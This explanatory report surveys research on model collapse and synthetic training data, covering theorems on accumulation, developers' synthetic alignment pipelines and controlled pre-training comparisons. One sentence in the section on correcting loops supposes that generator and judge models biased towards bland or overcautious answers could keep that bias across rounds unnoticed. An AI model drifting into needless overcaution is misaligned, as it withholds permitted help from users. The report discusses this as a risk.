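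The two regression results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that error stays below an upper limit, which should reassure a developer who fears that models will become useless. Dohmatob and colleagues show that error also stays above a lower limit, so a developer paying for ten times as much data needs to worry that the extra data won't reduce error past that point.

### What accumulation depends on

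Barzilai and Shamir (2025) asked whether the ceiling exists outside linear regression. They studied accumulation for models that choose the parameters under which the training data are most probable, which is also the aim of pre-training. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) summarises their work as showing that a chain of such models still approaches the truth under certain conditions, provided that the original human sample keeps growing. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites it as showing that accumulation prevents collapse only under regularity conditions, which are technical requirements on how well-behaved the model is. Large neural networks do not obviously meet such conditions, because many different settings of their parameters can produce the same output.

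Zhang and Chen identify another way accumulation can fail, before the final model is trained. In many statistical problems, researchers first select the most relevant variables and then fit a model to those alone. If earlier models supplied the labels, this selection can drop a variable that matters, and training on the remaining variables cannot recover it. Zhang and Chen demonstrated the effect on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression measurements. As the labels passed through more generations, the selected genes moved further from those that would have been selected using the real labels. A final model fitted to the real labels then did worse because the right genes were no longer among its inputs.

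In Zhang and Chen's theory, accumulating data helps if the important variables still rank above the unimportant ones in the combined data, because a larger sample makes the ranking clearer. If the synthetic labels have already reversed the ranking, more data only reinforces the wrong order. A developer who uses a model to choose which documents to keep could run into a similar problem, although Zhang and Chen did not test this.

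Xie and Hu conclude from their review that training on a mix of human and synthetic data leads to collapse once the synthetic share exceeds a limit, which varies with the task. This fits the fixed-share results better than the accumulation results, in which the error stays bounded even as the human share falls towards zero. The limit gives developers little guidance unless they know its value for their task.

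### One human data point in each round

*Lost in Retraining*, published by Jangjoo, Marsili, Roudi and a fourth author in *Physical Review Letters* on 14 May 2026, reports a result that appears to almost eliminate the problem. According to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, a single human-made data point is enough to prevent collapse, even if all the other data are synthetic.

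The theorem concerns exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. A few averages contain everything such a model can learn from a sample. When a model trains only on its own output, the expected value of each average in the next generation equals its current value, so the average has no tendency to return after a random change. If it has a highest and a lowest possible value, it drifts until it stops changing. For coins, this happens once a sample is all heads or all tails.

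Outside data provide such a pull. The "single data point" in Jangjoo and colleagues' work is one outside point added in every generation. They found that this can be enough to stop the model from getting stuck, however many synthetic points surround it. One point among a million would normally have no noticeable effect on an estimate, but in a closed loop it matters because it pulls in the same direction every time, while sampling errors point in random directions.

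The model avoids collapse without becoming accurate. The paper's formula for the long-run spread of the parameters applies to the height example if the standard deviation of 10 cm is known and only the mean is estimated. With one new human height per generation, the estimated mean keeps varying around 170 cm and is typically about 7 cm off, whether each generation adds a hundred or a million synthetic heights. Reducing the typical error to 1 cm would take about 50 new human heights per generation. Keeping old human data is far more efficient than using them once. A researcher who saved the one human height from each round would have 100 of them after 100 rounds, and their average would also be within about 1 cm.

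Other measures, such as regularisation, can prevent collapse in this setting. Regularisation penalises extreme parameter values during training, but it also makes the model drift towards the values with the lowest penalty. In one of the paper's examples, regularisation alone did not prevent collapse, but a small amount of outside data did.

Jangjoo and colleagues point out that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. Roudi told Live Science that the next step is to find out whether the principle holds for larger and more complex models. Until then, the result is evidence about how collapse works, but it isn't a sound basis for deciding how much human text a language model needs.

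### When new human and synthetic data arrive together

Wang, Niu and Li consider a situation closer to the web. Each generation adds new human data and new synthetic data to everything that came before, and the next model trains on the whole collection without knowing which is which. They call this contaminated recursive training. They measure how quickly the model approaches the true distribution by a rate r:

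error after t generations is at most a constant ÷ t^r

The rate r is either the rate at which the same kind of model would learn from human data alone, which is 1/2 in many simple statistical problems, or the human share of each new batch, whichever is smaller. Synthetic data therefore slow learning in this sense only when the human share is below the rate for human data alone, and r then equals the human share.

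The guarantee holds for any positive share of human data, but it is very weak when the share is small. At a rate of 1/2, the error bound halves when the number of generations grows fourfold. With 10% human data, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many generations, and with 1% about 10^30 times as many. These are upper bounds, so a real model could learn faster. But in simulations of 2,000 generations, Wang and colleagues found that the human share limited the speed of learning roughly as the theorem predicts.

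This is compatible with *Strong Model Collapse*, in which even a 1% synthetic share stops further progress, because Dohmatob and colleagues keep the mismatch between synthetic and real data fixed as the training set grows. In contaminated recursive training, the synthetic data come from the latest model, so they improve as it does, and the bad early batches become an ever smaller part of the collection. Real web text has features of both settings. New chatbots write better text than old ones, but the old text stays online, and a fault that all chatbots share would not fade.

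Wang and colleagues tested a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned it for fifty rounds on about a million tokens per round, of which none, 10% or all were human-written. Without human text, the variety of the model's output fell almost to zero and its predictions of human text got steadily worse. With 10% human text, its output stayed varied and its predictions improved throughout.

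This is the most encouraging experiment for a developer with limited human text, but its conditions were favourable. The 10% was new text in every round, so the model kept learning things it had not seen before. The team also carried the parameters over from round to round instead of training a new model each time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly cover the kind of loss that language models use in training. The experiment therefore supports the general idea but does not confirm the predicted rate.

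The theorem also assumes that the human data represent what the model should learn. If the data have a constant bias, the model converges to a result with the same bias. If developers gradually correct the data, the model's bias can shrink too, but no faster than the bias in the data.

### Which assumptions resemble a frontier training run

The least realistic assumption for pre-training is that developers delete all earlier data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. This is closer to accumulation, although developers choose how much of each source to include.

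They also expect this growth to end. A large developer's situation would then resemble the fixed-size experiments, in which Kazdan and colleagues saw a slow decline. But those experiments sampled at random from all the data, and a developer can give human text a larger share than random sampling would. The toy model and the theorem on contaminated training are then better guides, and in both the human share matters most. Neither matches exactly, because both use new human data in every round. Reusing stored text can preserve what it contains, but a model cannot learn from it about anything that happened later.

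New human text keeps appearing on the web, but developers have to guess which pages a model wrote, so they may not know what share of their data is human. Wang and colleagues add that people and models now write many documents together, so these documents can't be classed as simply human or synthetic.

Almost all of these models also feed their output into the next generation without the filters and tests that developers use. Wang and colleagues expect that such selection could reduce or increase the damage, but they leave it out of their theorem, along with the later stages of training. The theorems also mostly use the same kind of model in every generation. Real successors are usually larger and better trained, so the error each one adds should shrink over time.

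The number of generations is small in practice. Three versions of Llama are far fewer than the hundreds of generations in some simulations. Over three generations of the rent regression, replacement triples the first error and accumulation multiplies it by 1.36. If the first error is tiny, neither increase matters much. The language models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained had at most 125 million parameters, so we cannot tell from their measurements how large that error is in a frontier model.

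## How much alignment data is synthetic, and whether it forms a loop

Several developers now have models write most of the example answers and many of the preference judgements used in post-training. The second premise of the optimistic case is that this does not create a long loop in which models train one another without outside correction.

The chipmaker Nvidia, which also releases language models, has published unusually clear figures. According to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), models generated over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training, and people annotated only about 20,000 items. The model is old, but the report describes each step in enough detail to show where people still mattered.

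### From invented requests to ranked answers

Nvidia began by generating the requests with Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Mixtral listed broad topics and then narrower ones within them. Together with some topics that people had collected, these totaled 3,000. Mixtral wrote questions about each topic and then made them more specific, because the first versions were usually very short. For other requests, Nvidia gave Mixtral a web document and had it write a task based on the document, such as summarizing it.

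Nvidia mixed real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, with its synthetic ones. Its reward model rated Mixtral's answers to the synthetic requests as more helpful, on average, than its answers to the real ones. Nvidia concluded that the real requests were harder and more complex. Without them, the model would have trained on easier requests than people make.

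Nvidia turned requests into conversations for fine-tuning by having a model play both the user and the assistant for three turns. Nvidia gave the simulated user a personality and cut polite phrases such as "Thank you for", which real users seldom type. It then scored each conversation with the reward model and discarded those below a threshold.

For preference training, several models answered each request and Nvidia ranked their answers. Some requests have a checkable result. If a maths problem had a known solution, Nvidia could rank the correct answer higher, and a short program could check whether an essay had three paragraphs. Most requests, such as one for advice on a difficult letter, have no such test. For these, Nvidia first had a language model compare two answers, then asked it again with the order swapped, and kept the pair only if the model made the same choice both times. It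 later switched to the reward model. On a public set of hard chat comparisons, the reward model picked the better answer 87% of the time and the language-model judge 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The reward model learned from 10,000 answers that people had annotated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The other 10,000 human items went into fine-tuning. A small set of human judgements therefore determined the ranking of far more answers. This gives the human data more influence than their share suggests, but it also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. If the model scores blunt answers too low, it does so throughout the data, and these errors do not cancel out as sampling errors do.

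Nvidia went through this process twice. In the first round, it used data generated by Mixtral to align an unfinished version of its own base model (a model that has only gone through pre-training). The aligned model was better than Mixtral, so Nvidia used it to generate the data for the second round, which aligned a later version of the base model. Only the second round was recursive in the sense that one of Nvidia's own aligned models generated training data for the next.

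Nvidia reported that a student model can outperform the teacher model that generated its training data. This is plausible because the student had already gained more knowledge in pre-training than the teacher had, and the examples mainly trained it to use that knowledge. But the base model and the data both improved between rounds, so the result does not show the effect of recursion alone.

The 98% figure is a count of examples. The data sets that Nvidia lists add up to roughly 1.3 to 1.5 million examples, about 800,000 of which are for programming. Counting tokens instead can give a very different share, so shares from different developers are comparable only if they use the same unit. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a mixture of about 116,000 examples used to teach an Nvidia model Welsh, British customs and better command-line skills. Professional translators wrote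 32% of the examples but only 1.4% of the tokens, because a record of a model working at a command line is far longer than a translated sentence.

### Feedback from written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the other main source of synthetic alignment data. It replaces many human judgements about harm with judgements a model makes using a short list of written principles.

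The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a harmful request, for example by explaining how to open a neighbour's post without leaving a trace. The developer then shows the model one of the principles, such as that answers should not assist with crime, and asks it to criticise and rewrite its answer. The rewritten answers become fine-tuning examples. In the second stage, often called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the model writes two answers to each request and a judge model picks the one that fits a principle better. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and uses it to guide reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's original experiments, people still judged which answers were more helpful, and a model judged only harmfulness.

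The approach is still in use. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers. OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. A model is given the company's safety rules and writes example answers, which a second model grades.

Written principles are an unusual kind of human data because a few pages can guide any number of judgements, and the text stays the same from one generation of models to the next. This gives successive models a common reference. However, each model has to interpret the text, and that interpretation can drift between generations.

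### What developers disclose in 2026

Nvidia no longer says what percentage of its fine-tuning data is synthetic, but the share is clearly still high. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), released this October, the company writes that fine-tuning "consists mostly of synthetic data". Its report on a larger model from June, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), lists the sources for each skill. Most of the answers came from other developers' models, including the Chinese model families GLM, MiniMax, Qwen and DeepSeek, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

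| Skill | Source of the tasks | Models that wrote the answers | How Nvidia selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Real requests from two public collections | GLM-5 | A reward model picked the best of several |
| Contest programming | Problems from competition websites | GPT-OSS-120B | Kept only acceptable attempts |
| Software repair | Real problem reports on GitHub | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder | Rules excluded attempts with bad working habits |
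| Code for graphics processors | Open-source and Nvidia software libraries | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B | Ran the code and kept the fastest correct version |

Most of the tasks in this table come from people, but hardly any of the answers do. People contributed in other ways too. Nvidia worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer. Its staff wrote the strategies that a simulated user follows in long chats, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. The chip design data passed a check against criteria that people had defined. When a model translated safety examples into six languages, people inspected the best and worst translations.

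Other open developers, including the Olmo 3 team, also expand human material in this way. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models that the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released with their training data. The team started with about a million search queries typed by people and had a model write five variations on each of 565,000 of them, which brought the total to 3.83 million queries. For office work, it collected about 115,000 public documents, from spreadsheets to technical drawings. One model wrote requests based on the documents, and Kimi and DeepSeek models carried out those requests, producing 329,000 records of work containing 28 billion tokens. Each task may therefore be based on a document made by a person, but models wrote nearly every word of the training examples.

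The Chinese companies whose models serve as teachers describe similar methods. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that an earlier model, Kimi K1.5, and several specialised models wrote candidate answers for training Kimi K2, and that models or people then filtered those answers. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and the GLM-4.5 model were also trained on answers written by related models. The companies' reports include no figure comparable to Nvidia's.

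OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the synthetic share of their alignment data. The share for GPT, Claude or Gemini could be lower or higher than Nvidia's 98%, because the three companies can afford far more human work than 20,000 annotated items and can also generate far more synthetic data.

### Starting from a base model or from the last generation

Model-written alignment data form a harmful loop if errors carry over from one model generation to the next and accumulate. Errors can carry over through the data, when a model writes flawed examples for its successor, or through the parameters, when the successor starts as a copy of its predecessor.

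Developers often fine-tune a base model on synthetic data instead of further training the model that generated the data. In its second round of alignment for Nemotron-4, Nvidia used the new data to align a later base model. For R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a capable reasoning model, generated about 600,000 reasoning examples with it, and then fine-tuned the original base model on these and other data. The flaws in the examples remained, but any damage to the earlier model's parameters did not carry over.

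Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, tested how much this matters. They used OPT-125M, the same small model as in the *Nature* experiment, and 1,000 short passages of software documentation. In each generation, the latest model wrote a continuation of every passage, and the next model trained only on those continuations. They ran two chains of 50 generations, one that started training from the original OPT-125M every time and one that continued training the previous generation's model.

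After each generation, the model answered a fixed set of prompts, and a separate program converted every answer into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. Each answer is then a point in a space with 384 dimensions. Varied answers spread out in many directions, while similar answers bunch together. Gu and colleagues measured the spread as

variety = log(λ₁) + log(λ₂) + … + log(λ₃₈₄)

where each λ is, roughly, the squared spread of the answers in one direction. Because the measure adds up logarithms, it falls steeply if the answers stop varying in even a few directions.

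Variety fell by 151 in the chain that restarted and by 1,537 in the chain that inherited its parameters. Averaged over the 384 directions, the squared spread fell to about two thirds of its original value with restarts and to about 2% without them. The inheriting chain lost variety from the beginning, and the loss sped up sharply around the twentieth generation. Restarting greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it, because flawed data still passed from model to model.

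Some of this difference may reflect narrowing caused by so much fine-tuning on 1,000 short passages, whoever wrote them. Each generation made five passes over its data, so the inheriting model had gone through 250 passes by the end, while every restarted model had gone through only five. Gu and colleagues did not train a comparison model for 250 passes on human text.

A second measure in the same experiment also gives the opposite ranking, falling by 142 for the restarting chain and by only 2 for the inheriting one. Gu and colleagues explain that this measure allows generously for answers outside the sample, which can hide a real loss of variety. The inheriting chain repeated phrases much more, which supports their explanation. But they did not measure test loss, so the experiment is evidence about level B (rare cases and variety), not overall capability.

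Gu and colleagues regard the inheriting chain as the realistic one. Some projects do work that way, including Drayson's Jupiter-N, which started from Nemotron 3 Super, a model Nvidia had already aligned. Nemotron also wrote 22% of the training examples, which Drayson included to keep the model from losing old skills while it learned new ones. Jupiter-N's score on a school mathematics test stayed at about 94%, and its scores rose from 54% to 72% on a small Welsh test and from 44% to 53% on command-line tasks. One round of inherited parameters and self-written data did no visible harm. However, Drayson did not measure the variety of the model's output, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

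Inheritance also occurs within the training of a single model. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia trained more than ten specialist versions, each for a field such as software repair or web search. The main model then wrote its own answers, and the specialist for the relevant field assigned a probability to every token. Training moved the main model's probabilities towards the specialist's. Nvidia did this twice, and some of the specialists in the second round started from the improved main model.

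This loop does get feedback from outside. The software specialist, for example, earned a reward only when its changes to a program passed hidden tests. But Nvidia also saw signs that the procedure can go too far. During Nemotron 3.5 Super's training, some test scores peaked within a few steps and then fell. Nvidia split the training into two stages to avoid overtraining skills that improved quickly, and used a frozen copy of the model to preserve other skills.

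### What carries over between models

Starting from a fresh base model does not remove the influence of earlier models, because the models that generate its training data may have learned from earlier models themselves. Kimi K2 learned partly from Kimi K1.5. Its later relatives Kimi K2.6 and K3 generated examples for K2-Horizon, and Kimi K3 also supplied mathematics and science answers for Nemotron 3.5 Super. If Kimi models share a fault, it can spread to other developers' models even if they have never exchanged parameters. A student model can also pick up traits that are not apparent in the text it learns from.

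Models also do much of the judging. The reward model named in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) appears, from its name, to build on Alibaba's Qwen3. In the chat data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, GLM-5 wrote the answers and played the user, while an Nvidia reward model chose which answer to keep. The opening request may be the only direct human contribution to a conversation. People still influence the choice through the preference labels used to train the reward model, but these labels become less useful if newer models make mistakes that the labelled answers did not contain.

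Reusing an old data set preserves its errors but doesn't make them grow, because stored examples don't get worse each time a model trains on them. In this respect, reuse resembles accumulation. Nvidia took 45,000 safety examples from Nemotron 3 Super's data, had a model translate them, and trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on the resulting set of about 135,000. It then used largely the same set for Nemotron 3.5 Super. Reused examples do become outdated, however.

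Writing new answers to old problems is closer to replacement. Nemotron 3.5 Super used the same reasoning problems as Nemotron 3 Ultra, but Kimi K3 wrote new answers to the ones in mathematics and science. The restarting chain of Gu and colleagues was arranged the same way, with fixed human prompts and new answers in every generation. The important difference is that Nvidia switched to a stronger teacher from another company, whereas the OPT-125M models in the chain could learn only from the chain's own output. Nvidia observed that the student kept improving over several passes through Kimi K3's answers, while an earlier model had gained little after the first pass through DeepSeek's.

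Restarting from a new base model reduces the influence of earlier aligned models but no longer fully removes it, because base models are now usually trained partly on those models' output. The experiment restarted each time from OPT-125M, which predates ChatGPT and learned almost entirely from human text. Nvidia, by contrast, added a small number of question-and-answer examples to the last trillion tokens of Nemotron-4's pre-training. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it put fine-tuning-style examples into the stage that accustoms the model to long documents. The K2-Horizon team included instruction-following examples in pre-training, although they made up less than 1% of the data by file size, and used 70 billion tokens of programming work by a Qwen model in mid-training. Base models also learn from model-written pages on the web.

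### Whether anything corrects the loop

The K2-Horizon team's experience shows how a fault in synthetic data can enter a model and how developers can find it. In all 2.3 million records of programming work, the project happened to be in a folder called "workspace", so the model learned to look there. In a test where the project was elsewhere and the model wasn't told the location, it needed twice as many commands and its success rate fell by 40%. The team then varied the folder in its training data and added a step in which the model checks where it is.

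This kind of correction works only if someone tests the right thing. Nvidia added a mid-training stage to Nemotron 3.5 Super that consisted mostly of human software records, such as problem reports and the changes that fixed them. The model's standard score for software repair hardly changed, but its scores with five other programs for connecting it to a computer rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The usual test had missed a substantial weakness. Model-written transcripts from many such programs made up a tenth of the mixture and may account for much of the improvement, so the result is not clear evidence for human data.

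The published pipelines contain loops, but so far none is the long uncorrected loop that the premise rules out. Real requests, hidden tests, new preference labels and changes of teacher all add information that the previous model did not supply. Nvidia, for instance, collected new preference data for Nemotron 3.5 Super. The evidence is strongest for programming and mathematics, where a wrong answer can fail a test, and weaker for tone, judgement and safety, where one model often writes the answer and another approves it. If both models are biased towards bland or overcautious answers, that bias could persist through many rounds without failing any check, and only people who look at fresh answers are likely to notice it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish enough for outsiders to tell how often that happens.

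## Synthetic text in pre-training at trillions of tokens

Restarting from a fresh base model helps only if that model is sound. Developers now train base models on trillions of synthetic tokens, so the third premise of the optimistic case, that deliberately produced synthetic data start from human sources or pass a check, has to hold for pre-training too. Some ways of producing this text depend on human sources much more closely than others.

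### What each kind of text can add

Rephrasing stays closest to its source. Rewriting a post about a kettle as a household manual adds no facts, unless the generator, the model that writes the synthetic text, draws on its own training. Even so, Maini and colleagues found in 2024 that good rewrites of web pages help a model remember their content better than repeating the same pages does, according to *It's All Training*.

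A generator can also turn a document into questions and answers. From the forum post, it might produce the question "Can I use vinegar if my kettle has a rubber seal?" and an answer that warns against it. The fact comes from the post, but the format gives the model practice in producing it on request. Some questions do not need a generator. *K2-Horizon* appended questions, such as how often the letter g occurs, to good web pages and computed the answers with a program. The paper notes that this adds no information beyond what the page already contained.

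Reasoning traces write out steps that human authors usually skip. If the kettle holds 1.6 litres, a trace can include the calculation that it needs 0.8 litres of vinegar. This follows from facts already given, but a model can do only limited computation per token, so training on the written steps can teach it something that the facts alone would not. Traces can't replace observation, however, because reasoning about the post can't reveal which other kettles have seals that vinegar ruins.

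Text generated from a bare prompt, such as a request for a textbook chapter on household chemistry, has the weakest connection to human sources, because the generator supplies everything except the topic. Training on such text can pass a strong model's knowledge and errors to a weaker one. The text also favours the generator's most probable outputs, so it tends to leave out rare content.

These kinds overlap, and a human source may supply little more than a theme. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that turns any web page into a mathematical word problem with a solution. If the page were the kettle post, the generator would have to invent most of the numbers. Niklaus and colleagues found that a generator can follow this format perfectly and still get the arithmetic wrong or stray from the topic.

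### How much open developers use

Four of the six K2-Horizon models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion were synthetic. About 3.7 trillion tokens, nearly 17% of the corpus, were problem-solving trajectories, each containing a problem, the reasoning and an answer.

The full synthetic share may be higher. The team derived its final mixture from a candidate in which reasoning, instruction and similar generated data made up 45%, or about 10 trillion tokens. Another 37% was web text, but this included public datasets from Nvidia. About three quarters of what the team kept from those datasets is also synthetic, mostly rephrased pages, translations and question-and-answer pairs.

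Much of K2-Horizon's synthetic text has a clear link to human writing. For its largest collection, 3.2 trillion tokens, the team took questions from Quora and a public set of search queries, and had a model write about six million follow-ups. For each one, a search engine retrieved eight documents from the team's web corpus, and GPT-OSS-120B used them to write a text of a given type, such as a lesson plan or a legal memorandum.

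The mathematics data are the main exception. They are based on about 250 million problems, over 80% of which simple programs generated by filling in templates, such as whether a given large number is prime. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B then wrote 1.2 trillion tokens of solutions, which the team did not compare with reference answers. For most of these problems, neither half of the premise holds, since no person wrote the problem and nothing checked the solution. GPT-OSS-120B also rewrote Qwen3's solutions as study guides and dialogues, which added about 2 trillion tokens of synthetic text based on other synthetic text.

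The synthetic share of the training text is harder to determine for Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters from Arcee AI. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) write in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens: about 6.5 trillion by rephrasing web pages, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a mixture of 20 trillion. If every generated token entered that mixture once, 40% of the training text was synthetic, but the developers may have left out or repeated some of the generated text, and they give no percentage.

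Repeating sources can greatly increase the number of training tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) lists every source for Soofi S, a German model trained on about 27 trillion tokens. The sources for its first training phase contain about 16 trillion tokens, or 23 trillion counting repeats. The best web pages and their synthetic versions appear two to six times, while medium-quality pages do not appear.

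This complicates the first premise, that developers keep their human data and add to them. Anyone can still download the medium-quality pages, but Soofi S was not trained on them. The K2-Horizon team also discarded the lower tiers of Nvidia's web data. If unusual subjects and ways of writing are more common on pages that a quality filter rates as mediocre, the tail can shrink without anyone deleting human text.

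### Variety before verification

The K2-Horizon team calls diversity the main constraint on its synthetic data, because synthetic text easily falls into a few repetitive patterns at a scale of trillions of tokens. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote programming exercises, for example, it ended 73% of them by wishing the reader good luck, often with a rocket emoji. The team deleted these endings, but subtler patterns are harder to find and remove.

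To get more variety, the team gave the generator a different combination of inputs for every exercise. Each prompt contained one of 1,304 standard algorithms and data structures, 20 to 30 lines of real code as inspiration, and randomly chosen settings such as the difficulty and the field of application. There are about 66 billion possible combinations, not counting the code samples. In other collections, the retrieved documents provided much of the variety.

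The team measured repetition with a compression program, which replaces repeated passages with short references and so shrinks a repetitive collection more than a varied one. An early version of the pipeline, without retrieval or random settings, produced text that was clearly more repetitive than web pages. The final version's text was close to natural text in repetitiveness. This is good evidence against repeated wording, but the test can miss repeated ideas, because a thousand lesson plans could make the same few points in different words and still compress poorly.

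The PleIAs team also found that a single large model kept producing the same phrasings even when they rotated its instructions, so they trained a smaller model to write requests that vary in six controlled ways. Niklaus and colleagues used Qwen3 and SmolLM2 to turn web pages into mathematics problems, and models trained on SmolLM2's text did better. Of the outputs they examined, all of Qwen3's had both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. But SmolLM2's openings were more varied. Its most common one appeared three times, whereas 115 of 1,000 Qwen3 outputs began with the same introductory text.

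Concern for diversity is also one reason the K2-Horizon team left most of its synthetic text unchecked. It did not run the generated code or check the mathematics. The team argues that pre-training teaches a model to predict every token, so a solution with a wrong final answer may still contain thousands of useful tokens of correct notation and valid steps. Discarding the solution would lose those tokens and make the corpus less varied. The team did remove text that was faulty throughout, such as solutions that broke off or repeated themselves endlessly.

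Two exceptions together make up less than 1% of the synthetic text. A program checked 44 billion tokens of answers to instructions such as a word limit. In 38 billion tokens of tutoring dialogues, a model playing the teacher had the reference answer and decided when the student was right.

The argument for leaving errors in the data is strongest if they are random, because a model that sees many correct sums will learn little from an occasional wrong one. The argument is weaker for mistakes that a generator makes consistently, because those teach the model a wrong rule. The K2-Horizon team did not report how many of its unchecked solutions were wrong, or whether the same errors recurred.

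The finished models show no sign of general collapse. After pre-training and mid-training, the largest one scored 92.5% on a 2026 mathematics competition, higher than the four open models in the comparison. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 89.5%, slightly lower than all four. This fits the idea that training on synthetic text improves a model's skills more than its knowledge of facts. But the other models differ in many ways and may have been trained on synthetic text too, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

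### Controlled comparisons with web text

To isolate that effect, researchers train otherwise identical models on different text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, did this with over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with three kinds of synthetic text, all written by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Two were rewrites of web pages, one as clear encyclopedic prose and the other as questions and answers. The third was textbook chapters, which the model wrote using only keywords or an outline from web pages.

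Kang and colleagues measured test loss on a varied collection of human text and described how it falls with more training data by

test loss = E + B ÷ D^β

where D is the number of training tokens and E, B and β are constants fitted to the results. As D grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. If synthetic text raises E, the result is the error floor that Dohmatob and colleagues predicted.

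Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on the original web text. But when the training sets were large, models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds web pages reached the same loss with a tenth to a fifth of the data, for example 10 to 20 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rewritten text at any scale they consider foreseeable.

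Textbooks did worse than rewrites, and models trained on them alone had a clearly higher loss than models trained on web pages. A mixture with one third textbooks beat pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds textbooks remained worse. Kang and colleagues write that the textbook results follow patterns predicted by theories of model collapse. The difference between textbooks and rewrites supports the premise's emphasis on human sources, because the same generator did less harm when it had a whole page to work from.

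However, the baseline was weak because the web pages came from an unfiltered crawl full of menus, advertising and broken text. Rewriting the pages partly cleaned them up. Developers filter their pages first, so they should expect smaller gains.

Niklaus and colleagues used a stronger baseline. They had a small model rewrite web pages in various formats, then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens each, normally half synthetic and half original. They compared the average score on 12 tests with that of a model trained on DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web text, which scored 13.8 out of 100. The scores for four new formats were:

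| Format of the rewrite | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Table with a question | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorial | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Every format beat DCLM as part of a mixture, but only the mathematics problems beat it on their own. Many existing rephrasing methods brought no gain. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia, for example, scored 13.1. The best version of the team's final dataset, FinePhrase, scored 17.2. Repeating some runs with different random seeds changed the scores by at most half a point, so chance does not explain these gains.

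Rewriting made even poor pages useful. Models trained only on web pages that a filter rated highly scored 11.8. When the team replaced half of these pages with rewritten versions of pages the filter had rated very low, the score rose to 13.0. This suggests that developers could use human text they now discard.

Part of the improvement may come from practice with the format of the tests. With the table format, the score on SQuAD, a reading test, rose by 18.7 points, which would raise an equally weighted average of 12 tests by about 1.6 points. The score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that such gains reflect both better data and closer resemblance to the tests, and conclude that models still need web text for its varied language.

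The two studies disagree about the best mixture. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%, whereas Niklaus and colleagues got the highest scores with 60% to 80%. The difference is probably due largely to what they measured. Test loss on human text measures how well a model predicts human writing, while many of the 12 tests measure how well it answers questions. The prompts and generators also differed. A developer therefore can't treat 30% as a safety limit, and K2-Horizon's mixture exceeds it.

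The studies do agree that a bigger generator is not necessarily better. Kang and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from generators with more than about 8 billion parameters, and Niklaus and colleagues saw none beyond 1 billion for most prompts. If the facts come from the source page, the generator mainly needs to rewrite well, which a small model can do. Using a small model greatly reduces the computing needed. Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 processor-hours to produce 486 billion tokens with a small generator, while an earlier project, REWIRE, used about 352,000 to produce 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model. This reduction makes level C, gains worth their cost, easier to meet.

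DatologyAI's rephrasing method, which the company later built on for Trinity Large, also did well in direct comparisons. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that models trained on its data scored higher than those trained on Nemotron-Synth, Nvidia's rephrased web data, by an average of 3.1 points at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 points at 3 billion and 2.6 points at 8 billion, with gains on most of the 14 tests. Because Nemotron-Synth is also synthetic, these results show that some rephrasing methods work better than others, but not how much rephrasing adds to human text.

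### Training on synthetic text alone

If synthetic text were harmful in itself, a model trained only on it should do very badly. The PleIAs team tested this with its SYNTH corpus. Its main model has 600 million parameters and trained on 158 billion tokens, about two passes through the corpus. Qwen3-0.6B, a model of the same size, trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The SYNTH model scored 4.7 points lower than Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and only 0.7 points lower on open-ended ones.

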